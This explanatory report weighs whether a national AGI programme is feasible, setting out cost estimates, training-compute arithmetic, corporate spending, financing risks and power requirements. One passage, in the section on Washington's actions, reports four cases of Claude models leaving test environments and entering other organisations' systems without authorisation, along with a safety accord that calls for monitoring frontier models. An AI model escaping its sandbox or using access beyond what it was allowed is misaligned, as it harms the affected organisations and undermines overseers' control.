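# Is a national effort to build AGI feasible and worth its cost?

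## What a national AGI effort would be, and what governments have done so far

A national AGI effort is a programme that a government starts and largely directs, with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. Its funding would be comparable to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China put such a programme at the top of its recommendations. Companies have built the leading AI systems so far, so the proposal raises the questions of whether a government could build AGI and whether the public would get anything for its money that companies would not have delivered anyway.

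### What counts as AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition are not quite consistent, because a system that only equaled an ordinary person in every domain would meet only the first. Getting from the first standard to the second could take years of work.

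OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is easier to satisfy than the Commission's "every", so a system with one persistent weakness could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall short of the Commission's. But OpenAI also requires autonomy, which the Commission does not mention, and its definition, read literally, covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing as well as desk jobs. A programme director using OpenAI's definition might therefore declare success while one using the Commission's would still be seeking funding from Congress.

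This began to matter in practice in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its executives suggested that the release could mark the arrival of AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more guarded in the fuller remarks that Siegler (2026) quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

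Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Nvidia sells the chips the model runs on, so Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. KFYI's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported his statement alongside one from OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who put the lab "80% of the way" there. Australian specialists also disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

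Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too dismissive, since the dispute is partly about real and very large gains in ability. But neither Brockman's remarks nor Chen's estimate amounts to a claim that Astra meets the Commission's goal for a national programme, which is AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

### Scaling, and the units people measure it in

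A national effort would probably start from the method the leading companies already use, which is scaling up large language models. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly giving it text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Scaling means using more parameters, data and computing power with the same basic method. This appeals to governments because, if it works, money can buy progress without a scientific breakthrough.

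Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model at the time of writing in mid-2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 19 times as much.

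Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume that they reach 40% of that peak in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need around 1,700 years to train GPT-4. Developers cut the time to months by running many thousands of chips in parallel, which is why debates about AGI quickly turn to how many chips someone can get.

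They also become arguments about electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. New York City draws 5.7 gigawatts on average. By Berg and Ho's figures, a server with eight H100 chips needs 10,200 watts. With another tenth for cooling and other overheads, one gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a gigawatt supports more computing power every year.

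### What the Commission proposed

Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, which marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first of those ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. The recommendation included two specific requests.

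One is broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and funding to cover them. Multiyear contracts matter because Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, while a data centre takes longer than that to build and pay off. A company with a multiyear contract can borrow against it to build.

The other is a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest, for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, suppliers must fill the government's rated orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before those with the lower "DO" rating. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project had a similar privilege, coded AAA. In an AI programme, a DX rating could get chips, transformers or cooling equipment to a favoured site ahead of every other customer, but it would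 not by itself increase production. It may change little if the programme's contractors are companies that were already first in the queue.

The commissioners attached no budget and did not say which agency should run the programme or how anyone would know that it had finished. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters report on the day of publication, noted the lack of any specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Tong that China was racing towards AGI and that countries which exploit a new technology first can shift the balance of power. As an example of what government and industry might do together, he suggested faster permits for data centres. Faster permits may be useful, but they would cost the Treasury almost nothing and have little in common with the Manhattan Project.

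Two commissioners gave more detail in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken said that the programme would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He thought this followed precedent, saying that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also contracts with industry. He acknowledged the risk that people might lose control of such a system, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver was not troubled by the government's retreat from regulation and said that complacency while China surged ahead would worry him more. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington with the quality of its models shortly before the interview, and Kuiken advised expecting more such surprises.

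As its sponsors describe it, the plan is a large purchasing programme, but they do not say how large. Fortune's *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (2025) reported that critics of the Manhattan comparison would prefer research spread across governments, companies and universities.

### Stronger versions of the idea

Some months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a much more drastic effort in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He did not think this required outright nationalisation. The labs might have a relationship with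 the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

His reasons had more to do with control and security than with cost. He argued that a start-up cannot stop Chinese intelligence from obtaining a finished model, and that a chief executive should not command something as militarily important as a nuclear arsenal. He also doubted that competing companies would slow down together if their systems began to behave worryingly. Though unsure that a government would handle this well, he was confident that leaving it to companies would be worse.

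Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a prediction, and he thought sudden alarm would bring it about. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project developed in a similar way, but more slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his early research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after opinion among scientists had shifted. For AGI, Aschenbrenner expected growing agreement among experts and a few frightening demonstrations to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027.

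A year later, Berg and Ho tried to define what people mean by the phrase, using three features: the US government initiates the project, it consolidates the private sector's computing power and other AI resources, and total investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They estimated that those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year, respectively, in today's economy. They did not recommend or predict such a project, and they left open how secret it would be.

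These versions differ most in consolidation. Computing power for AI is widely scattered. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's total in 2025. A government that pooled the chips American companies own could attempt a training run that none of them could manage alone, without buying new chips. The Commission did not ask for pooling, and under its proposal several companies could take federal contracts, keep their own chips and continue competing. On Berg and Ho's list, the Commission's plan clearly has the first feature, lacks the second, and cannot be judged on the third until someone specifies a sum.

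Some of the companies expect closer ties with the state, though not necessarily of this kind. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI foresees periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation would be a precaution, whereas the Commission wanted a race.

### What Washington has done

In January 2025, two months after the Commission's report, President Donald Trump issued an order committing the government to keeping and extending the country's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the plan came out in July 2025 and called for removing regulations that hold the technology back. Trump had also announced Stargate,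 a $500 billion venture to build AI data centres. That figure matches or exceeds the scale of the Manhattan Project, but OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies pledged to raise the money, so it reflects private ambition more than public spending.

The federal programme closest in spirit to the Commission's is the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025 (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*), and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to build a shared computing platform where researchers can train models on the government's scientific data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House calls the mission its flagship effort in AI for science and says it joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities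 and the national laboratories.

Despite comparisons to the Manhattan Project, Genesis is meant to use AI as a tool for making discoveries in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. It could succeed completely without anyone building AGI.

A newer order is less like a national AGI effort than its title suggests. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey stressed in *AI by any other name?* that the change is one of language. The order keeps the existing definition of AI in federal law, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal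 definition of the new term to Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The renaming can cause confusion because researchers such as Aschenbrenner already use "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much smarter than humans. The statutory definition is far wider. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a program that suggests films. When federal officials now speak of a race for super intelligence, that does not by itself mean they have adopted AGI as a goal.

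On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable ones, should monitor them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and that the vice president also praised working with companies over regulating them.

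Aschenbrenner expected nearly the reverse. He thought alarming events, such as AI systems hacking on their own, would drive the state to take charge. Some events of roughly that kind have happened. Mascellino connects the accord's wording on hacking with a series of disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. The response was a promise of audits. These incidents were much milder than the ones Aschenbrenner imagined, and his forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But so far the government has moved towards partnership with the companies and has shown little wish to absorb them.

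The White House's website lists Genesis, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology and several schemes for schools. None of these is meant to build AGI. The list does not cover everything in agencies' budgets, and it would not show a classified programme. However, an effort on the scale of Apollo would need an enormous number of AI chips, and a government probably could not secure them without people in the chip market noticing. As of December 2026, the Commission's programme therefore appears to remain a proposal.

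### The chain a programme would depend on

Whether Congress should take up the proposal depends on five claims, all of which critics have disputed. The consequences of being wrong differ from claim to claim. A shortage of electrical transformers might delay the programme by a year or two, whereas a flaw in the underlying method could leave the government with a very expensive system that is not AGI. Even if the programme built AGI, it could still be a poor use of public money.

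1. Congress has to provide the money, probably for several years running, and critics think the bill would be too high.
2. The money has to turn into working chips with electricity to run them. Both are already in heavy demand, and priority ratings only decide who waits.
3. More computing power has to make models more capable, by enough to justify each further increase in cost.
4. That capability has to become general. Many critics regard this as the weakest link, because they believe that today's language models lack something that no amount of scaling will supply.
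5. The result has to be worth more to the public than what companies would have achieved without the programme.

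## How much money and computing power it would take

The Commission did not estimate the cost of its programme. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run could be bought with the same share of the economy that earlier national projects consumed. Their estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, close to 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. This is an estimate of what a budget could buy, but nobody knows how much computing AGI needs.

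### From a budget to a training run

Of their two benchmarks, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP ($122 billion a year) and Apollo's 0.8% ($244 billion), Berg and Ho use the larger. They suppose that the government spends it three years in a row, $732 billion altogether. A footnote to their article gives the rest of the calculation:

1. Hardware takes 80% of the money, about $195 billion a year.
2. A dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, which works out at about $45,000 per chip. Berg and Ho expect this to improve by 30% a year, so the second year's money buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much. By the end the programme owns chips with a combined peak speed of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, equal to about 17 million H100s.
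3. All of these chips work on a single model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed.
4. The chips store numbers in an 8-bit format instead of the 16-bit format behind the price figure. With less precise numbers each chip can do twice as many operations a second, so the total doubles.

Multiplied together, the inputs give:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

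Berg and Ho's second estimate starts from what companies were already buying. Using Nvidia's revenue and America's share of the world's AI computing, they valued the AI hardware in the country at about $99 billion in mid-2025, after writing off each year's purchases over four years. They then extended the revenue trend, which gave average spending of about $230 billion a year and a stock of 27 million H100-equivalents (chips of any kind with the combined computing power of 27 million H100s). They calculated that a 100-day run on that stock would perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same utilisation and precision as in the first calculation, though, the result is 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which fits their headline figure better.

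The two routes lead to similar estimates partly because they start from nearly the same sum. American companies were already on course to spend what the Apollo program cost, so the second route mostly involves pooling chips that companies would own anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and move scaling forward by about a year.

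### What moves the answer

Almost every input multiplies the result, so half the budget buys half the FLOP. Chip prices are among the less certain inputs. In *Compute Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the full cost of an H100-equivalent, including its share of the data centre, to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. That is less than half of what Berg and Ho's inputs imply. At Dean's prices, the same $732 billion would buy about 38 million H100-equivalents.

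Berg and Ho's other doubtful assumption, which is unstated, is that every chip goes to the final training run. No laboratory does this. Dean forecast that a leading company in 2027 would use about 20% of its computing power for training runs, 35% for research experiments and 20% to generate artificial training data, with most of the rest serving customers. If a national programme also used only a fifth of its chips for the final run, Berg and Ho's result would shrink by a factor of five.

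| Change to the first calculation | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Manhattan Project's share of GDP ($122 billion a year) | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Dean's lower chip costs | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| A fifth of the chips on the final run | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| A 200-day run | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

These differences amount to fairly short delays, because training compute has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a programme with half as much compute as another would be about five months behind it, and one with a fifth as much would be a year behind. A programme with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would therefore be only slightly behind one with Apollo's.

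Developers can get more computation without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. But the useful length of a run is limited because chips and methods improve while it goes on, and a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first.

Berg and Ho's three-year programme would have run to the end of 2027, but nobody has started it. If Congress funded the same programme from 2027 to 2029, and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, the first calculation would give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two years later than they had planned.

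### What the estimate leaves out

Staff pay is the least important of the omitted costs. Even 10,000 people paid $1 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about 4% of an Apollo-sized budget.

Experiments and failed runs cost much more than the final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Preparatory runs also take time, and extra money cannot easily shorten them. Developers normally test a method at several intermediate sizes before they commit to a large run, because some faults appear only at scale. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their programme would have to scale up by nearly three orders of magnitude in about two and a half years, and that GPT-4.5 took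 OpenAI longer, and far more human effort, than it had expected.

Running the finished model would also cost money, but the programme would already own the chips. After 100 days, the machines that trained the model could start running copies of it. The expense would then be mostly electricity, though using the machines this way would delay the next model.

Chip prices could change the estimate more. Berg and Ho assume that the government can order $195 billion of hardware a year without raising prices. If the extra demand raised prices by half, the training run would shrink by a third.

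A war over Taiwan could make these estimates irrelevant, because the island's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Berg and Ho note that such a crisis is one of the likelier reasons for Congress to start a national project, and that it would prompt the project just as it cut off the supply of chips. They also assume that the project could find enough electricity, which needs to be examined separately.

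### The largest run so far

The largest publicly known training run, for GPT-6 Astra, is much smaller than any of these figures. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, first published by The New York Times, puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Before Astra, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of chips is consistent with this. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports Brockman's statement that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. They were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Dean gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for such a chip. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days in the 16-bit format, or twice that in the 8-bit format.

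Berg and Ho's programme would therefore train a model with 120 to 200 times as much computing as Astra used. Private companies have also approached that scale more slowly than the earlier trend suggested. Astra used about two and a half times as much computing as Grok 3, the leader when Berg and Ho wrote in mid-2025. Fivefold growth a year would have produced a run more than six times the size of Grok 3's by September 2026. A company may have carried out a larger training run without disclosing it.

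### A trillion-dollar cluster and a European bargain

Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, contains the largest sums in this debate. A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one model. He estimated that the cluster used to train GPT-4 had the computing power of about 10,000 H100s and cost around $500 million to build. The $100 million often quoted for GPT-4 covers only renting the chips for a few months. Nobody can rent the world's largest cluster for so short a time, so someone has to pay the full cost of building it.

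He then assumed that training compute would grow tenfold every two years. At that rate, a cluster would have a million H100-equivalents and cost tens of billions of dollars in about 2026, and would have 10 million and cost hundreds of billions in about 2028. The 2030 cluster would have 100 million H100-equivalents, cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of the electricity that the United States now produces. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could do about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

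Aschenbrenner thought it pretty likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI. He expected the trillion-dollar cluster to be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out harder to build than he thought. His guess at the cost of AGI is therefore below one year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but he got it by extending a trend in capability that may not hold.

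At the cheap end stands a European proposal. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, costed a public laboratory for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They named it after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The total was €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each
- €5 billion for the equipment that connects them
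- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for maintenance, administration and other running costs

The report's energy budget looks high, since the price and load it assumes come to less than €1 billion. Either way, electricity is a small part of the total cost. A later blueprint from the International Center for Future Generations kept the range at €30–35 billion, with most of the money expected to come from the EU and member countries.

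Each superchip contains two Blackwell chips, so the laboratory would own about a million H100-equivalents. Its equipment and buildings would cost about €24,500 per H100-equivalent, which is very near Dean's figure for 2025 and well below Berg and Ho's. This is some reason to think that the American estimate is too high.

Juijn and colleagues wanted enough computing power to compete with the leading companies in 2026, and in hindsight they judged this well. They planned up to five campuses, and one campus with 40,000 superchips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a little more than Astra took. But according to PC Gamer, Huang said there were already plans to bring 400,000 chips online for OpenAI's next effort, which is as many as the European laboratory would have in total. The laboratory would also divide its machines among three to ten research programmes, because it aims to find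 more trustworthy kinds of AI and its designers thought it unwise to compete with American companies at what they do best. Around €10 billion a year therefore buys a place near the front for a short time, and getting far ahead would cost perhaps 20 times as much.

### What companies already spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about as much as Berg and Ho's programme would cost over three years ($732 billion). In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as a full year of spending at Apollo's share of GDP.

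Amazon told investors that it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google told them that its spending will "increase significantly", but neither gave a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars between them. The analyst firm TrendForce follows nine companies, four of them Chinese, and expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

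Some of this money is not spent on AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and much of the rest presumably paid for warehouses and delivery. National accounts give a stricter comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is almost as large as Apollo's share of GDP at its peak.

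Forecasts of AI spending that sounded extravagant have mostly turned out too low. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres. But Aschenbrenner overestimated the size of a single machine, forecasting one with a million H100-equivalents for about 2026, when Astra has roughly a quarter of that. Spending is spread across many companies, which use chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train their next model. Epoch AI estimates that even the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Pooling chips for one enormous run would therefore mean taking many of them away from other uses.

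Plans for later years are larger. Stargate's $500 billion over four years comes to $125 billion a year, almost exactly what the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would equal today. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of November 2, 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is more than Berg and Ho's entire programme would cost, though the spending is spread over a longer period.

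### Whether the boom can last

American companies are already raising and spending a larger share of GDP on AI than Apollo took, without a federal programme. Critics who call the sums for a national effort unrealistic are therefore wrong if they mean that no one can raise so much money, though they could still argue that no one should.

This does not show that Congress could do the same. Amazon's shareholders accept its spending because they expect a profit, while taxpayers would be asked to give up other programmes, or to borrow, for a return they may never see. Berg and Ho assume political support and do not estimate it. Still, the obstacle is political will, which governments have sometimes found quickly in an emergency.

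The second claim is harder to dismiss, because the companies have begun to spend faster than they earn. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow, with Google's at -$9.1 billion. Epoch AI had projected in June that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations that quarter.

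The companies can cover the gap for a while by borrowing, selling shares or letting others own the buildings. Meta, for example, will pay only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent starting in 2028 and 2029. Anthropic offered about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plan.

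Spending commitments for future years are a bigger worry than this year's bills. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that have not yet begun. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, relayed a report that Anthropic had signed about $530 billion of data-centre leases. Adding such figures together would count some spending twice, since Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies like Amazon, and one firm's commitment is often another firm's reason to build. This overlap also means that trouble at one firm would spread to others. If Anthropic could not pay, its landlords would be left with expensive buildings and no tenant.

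Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its commitments equal about 13 years of sales at the current rate, which would be reckless for a mature business. Quarterly growth has since slowed to 47%, but even that pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year. The commitments make sense if something like it lasts for two or three more years, but they become ruinous if growth stops soon. Customers are paying substantial and rapidly growing sums for AI, which was not true of many companies' products in earlier bubbles, but the investment already depends on growth that has not happened yet.

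Aschenbrenner cited two precedents to show that economies can mobilise vast sums for a new technology. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion, in today's money, in internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001, and private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of a year's GDP. He was right that economies can do this, but both booms ended in crashes that ruined many investors. The public still had the tracks and cables, and used them for decades. AI hardware would lose its value faster. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years, and chips lose much of their value sooner as better ones appear.

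A crash could help one of Berg and Ho's two routes to a national effort and hurt the other. The government could buy chips and half-finished data centres at a discount, so each dollar in the first calculation would buy more. The second route depends on companies continuing to buy hardware, and if they stopped, there would be far less to pool. If the programme used multiyear contracts, as the Commission proposed, its suppliers might be the companies in trouble, and Washington could end up paying to keep them in business regardless of progress towards AGI.

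## Whether there would be enough chips and electricity

In their second estimate, Berg and Ho put the programme at 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculated that these would need 7.4 GW of electricity, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant, and expected a determined government to find it without much difficulty. The real requirement is probably about 18.5 GW, because they seem to have counted only 40% of the power. This makes finding a site much harder, though it does not rule the programme out.

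### From chips to a power bill

Their calculation starts with the server:

1. At 10,200 watts for each eight-chip server, 27 million H100s would draw 34.4 GW.
2. Cooling and other overheads add a tenth, which brings the total to 37.9 GW.
3. Newer chips need less power for the same arithmetic. Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year and that each chip matches the trend for the year in which it ships.

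Berg and Ho's footnote also lists a utilisation of 0.4 among its assumptions, without showing where it enters the calculation. They almost certainly multiplied the power estimate by it. Efficiency gains alone could reduce 37.9 GW to 7.4 GW only if the average chip were five times as efficient as an H100, which would take almost five years of progress. The H100 came out in 2022, so the average chip would have to date from 2027, even though the programme would have been buying chips since 2025. If Berg and Ho also multiplied by 0.4, the average chip would need to be only twice as efficient, which is much more plausible. Without the utilisation factor, their 7.4 GW becomes 18.5 GW.

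Power use does not fall in proportion to utilisation, because utilisation measures arithmetic and a chip waiting for data still draws most of its power. The chips also account for only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with the rest going to other server parts, networking and cooling. The supply has to cover peaks too, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

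Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes two sites in Texas. The one at Abilene will use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, hold about a million H100-equivalents, and need 1.2 GW. The one in Shackelford County should be complete at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects it to hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 GW, because its chips should be much more efficient.

| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
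|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's figure | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| The same without the factor of 0.4 | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| Abilene | 1,200 | 32 GW |
| Shackelford County | 476 | 13 GW |

Berg and Ho's original figure would therefore require chips far more efficient than those Epoch AI expects a year after Berg and Ho's programme was due to finish. The corrected figure falls between the figures for the two sites.

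A training run needs less power if it is spread over a longer time. In a 2024 analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same size as Berg and Ho's, would need only about 6 GW. Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts (MW). A run 5,000 times larger would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. But by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used.

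Berg and Ho's training run needs more because it happens earlier and lasts only 100 days. Spread over 200 days, it would need half as many chips and about 9 GW. If the programme had only 7.4 GW and kept to 100 days, the run would have to be 2.5 times smaller. At fivefold growth a year, that is equivalent to a delay of about seven months.

### The largest sites

The data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power (power for the computing hardware, excluding cooling), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was the largest in September, at an estimated 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

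The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 7.4 GW in early 2029 and 18.5 GW in spring 2030. The plans that Epoch AI tracks fall short of this trend. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would give about 3.6 GW. The five largest planned campuses add up to 9.1 GW, about half of what the programme would need. Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has begun, so a larger one could still appear, but its construction would have to start soon.

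Stargate gives an idea of how quickly such plans get built. Its seven sites should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 only 0.3 GW was running, all at Abilene. By November, Abilene had reached about 824 MW for computing equipment. With cooling included, that is close to its planned 1.2 GW. Most of the other sites are due at the end of 2028. The whole $500 billion venture would therefore supply about half the electricity the programme needs, a year later than Berg and Ho wanted it.

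Berg and Ho looked only at a single site because it is the worst case. A developer can also train one model at several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. *AI energy use* lists an Epoch AI report that illustrates a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though the report predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Under Berg and Ho's second route, the government would pool chips that companies were going to own anyway, and most of those chips would already have power at their existing sites. The programme would then need fast links between sites more than new power stations. It would also have to guard a dozen sites, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's wish to move the work to a secure location.

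### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

The programme would need 18.5 GW, less than 4% of the 477 GW that American power plants produced on average in 2023. The difficulty is delivering that much power to one place within two or three years.

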